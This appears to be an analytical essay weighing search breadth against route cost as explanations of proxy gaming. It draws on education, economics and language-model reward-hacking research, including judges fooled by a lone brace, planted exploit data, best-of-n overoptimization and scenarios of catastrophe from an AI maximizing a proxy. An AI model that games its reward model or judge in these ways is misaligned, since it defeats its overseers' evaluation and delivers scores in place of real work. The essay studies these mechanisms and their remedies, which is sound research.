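# Route availability and route cost as explanations of why optimizers game proxies

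## The two claims and the terms they need

People and institutions often base decisions on a number that stands in for something harder to measure. Schools track test scores because they want students to learn, and universities count citations because they want good research. The number is a proxy, and the thing it stands for is the goal. The optimizer is whatever pushes the proxy up, such as a teacher, a company, a population under natural selection, or an AI model whose training rewards high scores. Optimizers often raise the proxy in ways that do nothing for the goal, and many researchers expect this to get worse as optimizers get stronger. One explanation is that a stronger optimizer finds more ways to raise the proxy. Another is that raising the proxy is easier when the optimizer bypasses the goal than when it serves it. These explanations are easy to confuse, but either can be true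 without the other, and they call for different remedies.

### A school and its test

When a school is under pressure to raise its pupils' mathematics scores, the score is the proxy and knowledge of mathematics is the goal. A route is any course of action that raises the score, and a school has several. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) treats having several routes as a precondition of the problem, because an agent with only one way of producing the proxy has nothing to switch to.

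In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) sorts what teachers do under such pressure. Advocates of testing hope that teachers will spend more time on instruction, work harder and find better methods. These routes are on-path because the score goes up through pupils learning more. Cheating is off-path because it raises the score some other way. Coaching, Koretz's word for drilling pupils on incidental features of the test, is usually off-path too. For example, some test items on Pythagoras's theorem use whole-number triangles such as 3:4:5, and one preparation book for the Massachusetts test advised pupils to memorise the common triples. A pupil who remembers the numbers can get the item right without being able to use the theorem.

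Gaming means taking an off-path route. AI researchers also call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Gaming doesn't require intention, as John and colleagues point out, even though the word suggests it. Selection or reinforcement can favour whatever produces the proxy.

Some routes fall between on-path and off-path. A teacher may shift lessons from untested topics to tested ones, which Koretz calls reallocation. This can be an improvement if the tested topics matter more, but it inflates scores if the neglected topics were part of what the score should show. Koretz gives each element of a pupil's performance a test weight (how strongly the score responds to it) and an inference weight (how much it matters to the conclusion people draw from the score). A route is off-path to the extent that it works on elements with more test weight than inference weight. Even coaching can be legitimate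 when an unfamiliar question format would otherwise hold scores below what pupils know. The division into on-path and off-path is therefore a simplification, and it is reliable only for routes that clearly belong to one category.

### Causal Goodhart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind this observation, of which causal Goodhart is the one relevant to routes. In causal Goodhart, two quantities move together, someone acts to raise one of them, and the other doesn't change because the action did not work through the link between them. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. In causal terms, a route is a way to intervene, and what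 matters is which quantities the intervention changes.

In the school example, learning affects the answers on the page, and the answers determine the score. A teacher who changes the recorded score affects only the last item in that chain, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. A teacher who alters the answer sheets acts on an intermediary, one step earlier, and also leaves learning unchanged. In their remaining case, two test scores share a cause. If a teacher trains general test-taking skill, both scores rise and each predicts the other less well than before, though the pupils may be no worse off.

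None of this requires a mistake about how the world works; the teacher with the eraser understands the causal chain. Although the manipulation is the same, Manheim and Garrabrant classify a teacher who answers to someone else's metric as an adversarial case, because the person manipulating the metric is no longer the person who holds the goal. Causal Goodhart describes what goes wrong when an optimizer takes an off-path route, but not why it takes one.

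### The availability claim and the cost claim

An optimizer's search breadth is the number of candidate routes it examines before choosing one. Its found set is the routes it has discovered and can choose among. The availability claim is that gaming increases because stronger search enlarges the found set. *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on AI alignment named after a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, likewise argues that a more powerful AI searches a larger space and so would "find smaller loopholes, blow up more minor flaws". The essay combines this with the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to be one whose value has been overestimated.

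The cost claim is that optimizers take off-path routes because these cost less, on average, than on-path ones. English hospitals in the 2000s had to meet targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that some hospitals kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, compared with 69% in a survey of patients. Relabelling a stretcher is an easy idea to find, and hospitals presumably chose it because a real bed, with staff, costs far more.

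Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, building on earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, uses a small model to show that scarcity alone can make optimizing a proxy reduce true value. The model has two valuable features, x and y, and true value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The proxy counts only x. Suppose the optimizer starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where true value is 6. If y stays at 3, x can rise only to about 3.58. Raising x further requires reducing y, and the proxy reaches its maximum at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, where true value has fallen to about 4.25. The model contains no uncertainty, so the loss does not depend on anyone discovering a hidden trick. This result is not quite the cost claim, though. It shows the optimizer taking resources from the feature the proxy omits, but it does not show whether off-path routes are cheaper on average.

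### What "available" and "cost" cover

People use "available" to mean three things: that a route exists, meaning that taking it would raise the proxy; that the optimizer can execute the route; or that the optimizer has found it.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show that a loophole can exist and be easy to execute without a model taking it up. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge of its answers. In an audit, one of their judges marked a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of the problems. Yet a model trained against that judge without help gave only 5 answers of any of the 14 exploitable types the researchers tracked in 76,800 attempts, and never took up an exploit. When they planted such answers in the model's earlier training data, models trained against the same judge on hard problems took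 up an exploit in all three runs. Training can only reinforce what the model tries, so a list of a judge's flaws is a poor guide to which ones a model will exploit.

The found set contains only routes that exist, that the optimizer can execute and that it has found. The availability claim is about this set, so proof that the proxy has a flaw is not by itself evidence for the claim.

Cost is what a route takes from the optimizer for a given gain in the proxy. It has four parts:

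- effort, such as the work of teaching a theorem as against a list of triples;
- time;
- risk of failure, since a route that works half the time needs two attempts on average for one gain;
- expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the sanction.

Route cost does not include what it takes to discover the route. That belongs to search, and counting it as cost would make the two claims harder to tell apart. The line between cost and execution is less clear. If a task takes an expert an hour and a novice a year, we can say either that the novice cannot do it or that the novice faces an enormous cost. The choice matters little as long as it stays the same throughout.

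Teacher cheating shows these components at work where discovery is hardly an issue. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of Chicago elementary classrooms each year. They looked for suspicious blocks of answers and for score gains that vanished the next year. When the city retested classrooms under close monitoring, scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a full grade equivalent (NBER, *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, 2003). Presumably every teacher knows that answer sheets can be changed, but the frequency of cheating responded strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives.

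### Willingness

Even so, most Chicago classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating. Fear of detection may explain part of that, but people also hold back in experiments that remove the fear. *Preferences for Truth-telling*, by Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, pooled studies in which participants saw a random outcome such as a die roll, reported it, and received money in proportion to the number they reported. No individual lie could be detected, and the lucrative route was obvious, took no effort and carried no penalty. More than 44,000 people in 47 countries took part, and on average they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Raising the stakes 500-fold did not remove the effect.

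Neither availability nor cost, as defined above, accounts for this. Explaining it requires a third factor, willingness, which is the optimizer's readiness to use a known off-path route at given costs. Norms shape willingness in people, and training shapes it in AI models. We treat it separately from cost because someone can change it without changing the route, the effort or the penalty, though one could instead count reluctance as a psychological cost.

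### Four routes

Suppose an optimizer can raise its proxy by the same amount along any of four routes, and takes the lowest-cost route it knows. Routes A and B are on-path and have costs of 10 and 8. Routes C and D are off-path and have costs of 9 and 3.

| Case | Found set, with costs | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weak search | A 10, B 8, C 9 | B, on-path |
| Stronger search | A 10, B 8, C 9, D 3 | D, off-path |
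| Stronger search, but D costs 9 | A 10, B 8, C 9, D 9 | B, on-path |
| Weak search, honest work costs 4 more | A 14, B 12, C 9 | C, off-path |

When stronger search finds D, the optimizer starts gaming. This gaming depends on both the discovery and D's low cost, although an observer would naturally credit the search. If D had cost 9, finding it would have changed nothing. In the bottom row, the optimizer learns nothing new. It already knew about C but didn't use it until the cost of honest work rose.

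The optimizer chooses by comparing the lowest-cost route it has found of each kind, so the averages in the cost claim can mislead. Off-path routes already cost 6 on average and on-path routes 9 when search was weak, yet the optimizer picked B because it had not found the off-path route that lowers the average. It games when the lowest off-path cost in its found set is below the lowest on-path cost, and a change in either the found set or the costs can reverse that comparison. Reluctance to game acts as a surcharge on off-path routes. With D at 3 and B at 8, a surcharge above 5 keeps the optimizer on B even though it knows about D. This arithmetic does not cover an optimizer that would refuse D however much more B cost.

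Remedies also act on either availability or cost. Closing or hiding D makes it unavailable, so the optimizer returns to B. Acting on cost can mean a penalty that adds 6 to D, or help that lowers B from 8 to 2. Each of these remedies works in the table, but they differ in how they handle undiscovered routes. With D closed, the optimizer could still find a route E that costs 4, which is less than B's 8. If help lowers B to 2, B beats every off-path route that costs more than 2, discovered or not. A penalty covers an undiscovered route only if the inspectors would notice someone using it. Where gaming costs almost nothing, though, no realistic amount of help makes honest work cost less, and closing the route may be the only remedy left.

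Real measures are sometimes hard to classify. New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents, were for years marked by teachers at the pupils' own schools. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the scores that would have fallen just below the pass marks. In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that had narrowly failed, and manipulation dropped by about 80%. In 2012 it gave the marking to teachers from other schools, and manipulation disappeared. Moving the marking acted on availability, because teachers still knew the route but could no longer use it. The ban on re-scoring is harder to classify. Teachers could still be generous on the first marking, but it was probably more trouble, and they probably knew less about who needed the extra points. Dee and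 colleagues write of teachers' "willingness or ability" to manipulate scores. They also found that school accountability and performance pay could not explain the practice, and they think an important motive was to spare pupils the consequences of failing. If so, weakening the rewards that schools got for high pass rates would have done little to stop it.

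## The view that wider search explains gaming

The availability claim matters most to people who worry about optimizers much stronger than a teacher who changes test answers. *Goodhart's Curse* describes an AI that maximizes a proxy, U, which its designers hoped would match what they really value, V. The AI searches only for very high values of U, but these are unusually likely to lie where U overstates V. A stronger AI finds more of these places because it searches more widely, and the argument does not depend on how much effort any route takes.

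### The optimizer's curse

The statistical half of the argument comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) considered someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because an option is more likely to win when its error is in its favour. Suppose three options are all truly worth 0 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85. Increasing the number of options to thirty raises this average to about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

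So far the result is disappointment rather than harm, because every option was worth the same. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example in which the optimizer loses something. Five options are each worth 10, and the noise in their estimates has a standard deviation of 2. Another five are each worth −20, with a noise standard deviation of 100. The highest estimate will be around 12 among the good options and around 96 among the bad ones. An optimizer that trusts the estimates picks a bad option about nine times in ten. With one option of each kind it would do so 38% of the time, and with fifty of each almost always. Half the options are bad in all three cases, so the change comes entirely from looking at more of them. A bad option that wins through a lucky error corresponds to an off-path route, because its high score does not come from its real value.

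The curse weakens when options really differ by more than the noise. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the original article, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With no spacing, the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the chance of choosing the best option is one in three. With a spacing of one standard deviation of the noise, the disappointment is 0.54 and the chance is 73%. At three standard deviations they are 0.07 and 98%. (The article had put the disappointment at a spacing of one at only 0.22, so the curse is more persistent than its first readers were told.)

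Smith and Winkler also proposed a remedy. They would pull each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and pull harder when the estimate is noisier, so an estimate of 96 with noise of 100 would count for very little. This helps a decision-maker who wants the true value and knows how noisy the estimates are, but it helps less when the objective itself is wrong. *Goodhart's Curse* considers an AI that treats U as its current best guess about a formally defined target. As the AI learns more, its guess gets closer to that target, but the target may be wrong. If the designers defined human values as whatever human brains want most, a well-informed AI might conclude that it should give everyone heroin.

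### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is the purest case of wider search. A language model writes n answers to the same prompt. A reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The score is the proxy and n is the search breadth.

In best-of-n sampling, generating an answer takes about the same effort whether the answer is excellent or exploits a flaw in the reward model. Long answers take more computing than short ones, but the selection rule ignores this, and the system generates all n answers before it picks one, so it saves no effort by picking one that exploits a flaw. The same model also writes the answers at n = 1 and n = 1,000, so its tendency to game does not increase. If gaming increases with n, the reason is therefore not that gaming takes less effort.

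Researchers usually plot results against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of n. This quantity measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the distribution the model started with, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to express how much optimization has taken place. If someone keeps drawing until an answer lands in the top tenth, the divergence is log 10, where log is the natural logarithm. Best-of-n is roughly like insisting on an answer from the top 1/n, and the usual formula is

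KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula subtracts (n − 1)/n from log n because the best of n draws sometimes falls short of the top 1/n. If all possible answers are ranked by score from 0 to 1 and the winner's rank is u, the density of u is n·u^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single random draw. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u is −1/n. The divergence therefore grows very slowly with the number of draws, from 0.64 for n = 4 to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

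Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for several years, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. Once both answers have come up, further draws add nothing new, so n overstates the amount of search. The formula is close to correct when each answer is improbable and n is small enough that repeats are rare, which is plausible for long free-form text.

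### How true quality changes with n

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as n grows. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences, and used these as proxies. Under best-of-n selection the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score went on rising. The curve that fitted the gold score was

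R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

R is the gain in gold score over an answer picked without selection. The coefficient α is the gain per unit of d at the start, and β is the rate at which the gain per unit falls as d grows. R peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, beyond which selection gives worse answers than taking the first one. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak comes at a divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 draws, but the gain does not vanish until roughly 200 billion draws. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores held up better under the same amount of selection.

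Gao and colleagues also interpret the two coefficients. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the gold score rises by a fixed share of any gain in the proxy. That share is the variance of the gold score divided by the sum of the two variances, so if the noise varies as much as the gold score, the gold score rises half as much as the proxy. Such noise makes the proxy too optimistic but never makes the gold score fall, and they connect it with α. They attribute the fall, and therefore β, mostly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a reward model may have learned that longer answers are better and apply that rule to answers so long that it no longer holds. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments did not test it directly.

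The experiments used GPT-3 models, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still describes the rise and fall as a common trend in best-of-n sampling, and adds that combining several reward models reduces the problem without eliminating it. The pattern is not inevitable, however. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that under fairly general conditions the expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore improve throughout, decline throughout, improve and then decline, or decline and then improve.

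How far search can usefully go depends on the quality of the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that more training data gave better gold scores, but had no clean law for the relationship. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the achievable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted divergence. Wider search therefore increases the achievable gain only until K reaches about log M. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain followed √log M closely, although plain log M fitted almost as well with the smallest proxy. If this is right, adding data is an inefficient way to make search safer, since √log M grows by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000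 comparisons.

The proxy they construct in their proof is the best estimate of true reward that the comparisons allow, so the expected true reward of whatever the optimizer picks equals its expected proxy score. Searching harder against such a proxy eventually stops helping, but it doesn't hurt. The same is true for a decision-maker who follows Smith and Winkler's remedy with the right assumptions. True reward can fall only if the proxy has errors that nobody has adjusted for.

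### Larger policies

Gao and colleagues compared policies (the models that write the answers) with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found almost no difference in how much they gamed the proxy. This surprised them, since one might expect the larger policy, as the more capable optimizer, to game more. The larger policy wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Three years later, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cited this result to support its choice of policy.

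The result counts against treating "more capable" and "searches more widely" as the same thing. It does not count against the availability claim itself, because at any given n the reward model ranked the same number of answers from each policy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that two policy sizes are very few. They add that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends might not hold for models that can.

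Newer evidence suggests that policy size can matter. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories. At each step the policy wrote pairs of stories, a 4-billion-parameter judge model chose the better one in each pair, and training made the preferred kind more likely. A separate 32-billion-parameter model supplied the gold ratings. Against judges that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold rating at around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. Against judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies just did better.

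This pattern fits the idea that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Raychev and colleagues mention that possibility but say they cannot identify a mechanism from their data. The comparison with 2022 is also inexact. Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal divergence, and a large policy may simply change more per step. Training, unlike best-of-n, also alters the model that generates the answers. The safest conclusion is that the independence from policy size found in 2022 does not hold in general, but it is unknown whether wider search is the reason.

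### Whether the new routes are off-path

A wider search also finds better on-path routes. If one answer in 1,000 exploits the reward model, a hundred draws have about a 10% chance of including one. They have the same chance of including a brilliant answer that is equally rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the more general point that a method that moves further from its starting point may run into larger errors in the evaluator, or may move in a direction where the evaluator is accurate. The availability claim therefore also needs the premise that the best of the newly found routes tend to be off-path.

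A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose an ordinary answer has a true quality of 5 and a score of 5. One answer in 20 is excellent, with a quality and a score of 8. One answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and has a quality of only 2. The table gives the results of best-of-n when the exploit scores 9, above an excellent answer, and when it scores 7, below one.

| Draws | Exploit found | Exploit chosen, if it scores 9 | Average quality | Exploit chosen, if it scores 7 | Average quality |
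|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.1 | 0.1% | 5.1 |
| 20 | 2% | 2% | 6.8 | 0.7% | 6.9 |
| 100 | 10% | 10% | 7.4 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 63% | 4.2 | 0% | 8.0 |

The optimizer finds the exploit equally often in both versions. When the exploit scores 9, quality rises and then collapses, much as in the experiments. When it scores 7, wider search almost eliminates gaming, because the search nearly always finds an excellent answer that outscores the exploit. The reward model still overrates the exploit by five points, so even a large error in the proxy causes gaming only if it changes which answer wins. In Wahi's limiting case, the reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, so it ranks answers perfectly and cannot make quality decline under best-of-n.

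Gao and colleagues confirmed the premise by measurement for the reward models they tested. After the gold score peaked, wider search selected answers that were worse on average than the ones they replaced. The gap between proxy and gold scores is weaker evidence, because it can grow while true quality is still improving. In that range, gaming accounts for part of the gain in proxy score, but the optimizer is still worth running.

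Other examples have the premise built in. The bad options in *Goodhart's Curse* win because their noise is fifty times larger than that of the good ones. If all ten options had noise of 2, a bad option would essentially never win, however many the optimizer examined. If the good options had the large noise instead, wider search would favour them. Khalaf and colleagues ran a synthetic experiment with 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest scores, where they made the true reward fall as the score rose. If that region is the top 5%, the winning answer comes from it 5% of the time with one draw, 51% with fourteen and 92% with fifty. The experiment shows clearly how search leads an optimizer into a bad region, but it cannot show that real proxies have their bad regions at the top, since the researchers put this one there.

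*Goodhart's Curse* concedes that no one has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. It includes a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant, in which the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, so choosing the option with the highest proxy value is the best way to get a high value of the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) similarly proves that selecting harder on the proxy raises true value without limit if very large errors are rare enough. Whether wider search leads to gaming therefore depends partly on the tails of the two distributions.

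To support the premise, the essay gives the example of an AI trained to produce smiles as a proxy for happiness. Making people truly happy would produce more smiles than usual, but covering everything in microscopic smiley faces would produce vastly more, perhaps 10^30 times as many, with no happiness at all. The essay informally suggests that the proxy has many peaks, with the goal at one of them and the highest peak somewhere else. That seems plausible for a measure as crude as counting smiles. It is less obvious when the best honest work already scores close to the maximum, because an exploit then has little room to score higher.

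The most developed formal version of this view is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI that maximizes a fixed proxy for outcomes produces a catastrophe, although random behaviour would be safe. To avoid this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The most important condition is an assumption that an AI maximizing an arbitrary reward function, one that contains no information about human preferences, would do far worse than one acting at random. In other words, almost all the ways of scoring extremely well on an arbitrary measure are bad for people. The paper supports this assumption with the example of a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to satisfy a randomly initialized neural network. The assumption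 is persuasive for that robot, but it is an open question how far it applies to weaker optimizers and better proxies. The paper's own theorem allows for a middle range in which limiting the AI's capability by the right amount gives valuable outcomes.

If wider search explains gaming, the obvious remedy is to search less. Khalaf and colleagues provide a method for choosing the n at which true reward peaks, but it requires a sample of answers with their true rewards, and the proxy was supposed to make such measurements unnecessary. Restricting search also fails when an exploit lies close to the starting point. Wahi reports that a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, while the system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change. When an exploit is very rare, wide search looks harmless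 for a long time. In the experiment described earlier, a small model gave exploitable answers only 5 times in 76,800 attempts. At that rate, best-of-n would need more than 10,000 draws for an even chance of including one.

In the four-route example, the optimizer ranked routes by cost. In best-of-n, all answers cost the same and are ranked by score, but score plays a similar role because an answer that scores higher for the same effort has, in effect, a lower cost per point. A larger n explains why gaming increased in these experiments, because nothing else changed, but it could have that effect only because some off-path answers already outscored the honest ones. In the table, when the exploit scores 9, raising n from 20 to 1,000 increases gaming from 2% to 63%. With n held at 1,000, raising the exploit's score from 7 to 9 increases gaming from nearly zero to the same 63%.

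## The view that cheap unintended routes explain gaming

In best-of-n sampling, every answer takes the same effort to produce, and only the number of answers sampled changes. Economists have long studied the opposite case, in which people know every way of raising the proxy from the start and choose by comparing effort with reward. Gaming occurs in these models too, even though they involve no search. The view that low-effort routes explain gaming draws on these models and on a separate argument about why routes that bypass the goal should take little effort.

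### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a teacher who can spend time on basic skills, which a standardized test measures, or on creative thinking, which it does not. An hour of either is equally tiring, so the strain on the teacher depends only on the total number of hours. The teacher earns a fixed salary plus a bonus for each point of measured performance.

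Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so the teacher on a fixed salary works a certain number of hours anyway and is willing to divide them as the school prefers. Any bonus for basic skills, however small, makes the teacher drop creative thinking altogether, because only hours spent on basic skills earn the bonus. The bonus changes the return on an hour of effort but not the found set, since the teacher always knew how to teach both.

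When an essential task can't be measured, it may be best to offer no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder completely neglects those. The best contract then pays a fixed sum, even if the builder does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this result to explain why bonuses for timely completion are rare in home renovation but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

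The result is less stark when the tasks compete only partly for the agent's time. If measurement is exact, the best bonus is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what an extra hour of measured and unmeasured work is worth to the employer. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂, which comes from the agent's cost function, is how many unmeasured hours each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on creative thinking, which is worth three times as much per hour. The formula gives 1 − 3 × 0.5 = −0.5, so a bonus for test scores does harm.

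Most of the damage in this model comes from neglect. Teaching basic skills is useful work, so a teacher who does more of it is closer to what Koretz calls reallocation than to cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a clearer case of gaming, in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils answers to questions on a statewide test in 1989 to get a better performance rating. They add that the model can include an agent who manipulates the measure at some cost. In slides for a Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) lists fake performance at the bank Wells Fargo among scandals that illustrate multitasking.

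### How effort becomes a score

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) treats gaming as an activity separate from honest work. In its main example, a student's grade depends on a test and homework. The student can cheat on the test, copy homework answers from the internet, or study, which raises both marks.

The student has a fixed budget of effort, B, to divide among these activities. Each activity converts effort into marks at its own rate. In their example, a unit of effort (say an hour) spent studying adds 2 points to the test and 2 to the homework, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. The general formula for a measured feature i, such as the test mark, is

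Fᵢ = fᵢ(Σⱼ αⱼᵢ xⱼ),

where xⱼ is the effort spent on activity j and αⱼᵢ is its conversion rate. The function fᵢ allows for diminishing returns. The teacher sees only the marks and combines them into a grade, and the student, who knows all the rates and the grading rule, picks whatever division of effort gives the highest grade.

An hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5 times as much to the mark it affects as an hour of studying does. But whether the student cheats or copies depends on how the teacher weights the marks. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the grade, with diminishing returns left out.

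| Weight on the test | Study | Cheat on the test | Copy homework | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 3 | 0 | Cheat |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Study |
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copy |

Studying is the better use of time whenever the test's weight is between one third and two thirds, because an hour of study counts towards both marks and an hour of gaming towards only one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan determine whether any grading rule can induce study by finding the least effort that could replace an hour of it without lowering either mark. Here the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. Together these take longer than the hour of study, so a suitable rule exists. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes of each, and could use the remaining 12 minutes to raise both marks further. No choice of weights would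 then induce study. With two marks, gaming can be up to twice as productive as study on each before study becomes impossible to induce. If the test were the only mark, study would be impossible to induce whenever cheating was more productive.

The general condition has the same form. It depends on the smallest total effort, spread over any activities, that yields at least as much of every feature as one unit of effort on the activity the evaluator wants. This is never more than one unit, because the desired activity is itself one of the options. If it is less than one unit, agents will put no effort into the desired activity under any rule that rewards higher marks. If it is exactly one unit, a weighted sum of the features can make that activity an optimal choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan extend the condition to combinations of activities, and show that whether a rule can induce an effort profile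 does not depend on how much total effort an agent has.

This remedy does not rely on hiding routes. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that keeping the grading rule secret is a robust defence, since people can work it out from the decisions it produces. But real agents often know less than the student in the model. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to agents who may not fully know the rule or how their actions affect the features, and to more general costs.

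### A shared resource limit

Neth's two-feature example, in which raising x eventually required reducing y, is a small case of the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). That model has any number of attributes that people value and a proxy that includes only some of them. A shared resource limit prevents the optimizer from raising every attribute indefinitely.

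"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This can be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. But if a missing attribute can fall far enough, and any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, the loss has no limit. The result holds whatever algorithm the optimizer uses.

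Their example is a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose these two start at 2 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and no attribute can fall below zero. True value is then 16. As the optimizer raises the proxy, true value climbs to 20, where all four attributes equal 5. It falls back to 16 when revenue and engagement quality reach 7 each and diversity and well-being drop to 1 each. When the proxy reaches its maximum, diversity and well-being are zero and true value is about 14.1. That last step raises the proxy by only about 0.14, while diversity and well-being lose one unit each.

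The optimizer can easily neglect diversity and well-being here because the proxy doesn't penalize it for what it uses up. It can improve the proxy without reducing them only by using spare capacity, which runs out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in the proxy would be a gain in true value if the optimizer had to keep the missing attributes at their starting levels and the proxy valued the rest as people do. They acknowledge that keeping the missing attributes at those levels is difficult when they are numerous and unknown.

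### Why gaming should be cheaper

These models show what happens when gaming yields more per unit of effort than the intended route, but only the resource-limit model explains why it would. Kleinberg and Raghavan assume a rate of 3 for cheating and 2 for studying.

One reason unintended routes are often easier is that they only have to raise the proxy, while an intended route must also achieve the goal. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected cases in which simulated evolution produced something its designers did not want, and they say that exploiting a loophole is often "functionally simpler" than achieving the desired outcome. In one case, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to repair a faulty sorting program, and their tests checked whether the output was in order. A proper repair has to sort the numbers and keep all of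 them, but the evolved program passed the tests by returning an empty list, which counts as sorted.

In another experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Food and poison always alternated, so the animals could succeed by treating each item as the opposite of the last, without looking at it. The successful neural networks had almost no connections, so this solution was literally simpler.

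An optimizer can also game a proxy because the intended route takes longer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose proxy gives some reward for reaching an intermediate goal and a much larger reward, M, for reaching the real one. The agent averages M/20 by staying at the intermediate goal. Pursuing the real goal would require it to spend a very long time in another state, lowering its average below M/20, so it stays at the intermediate goal even though it could reach the real one.

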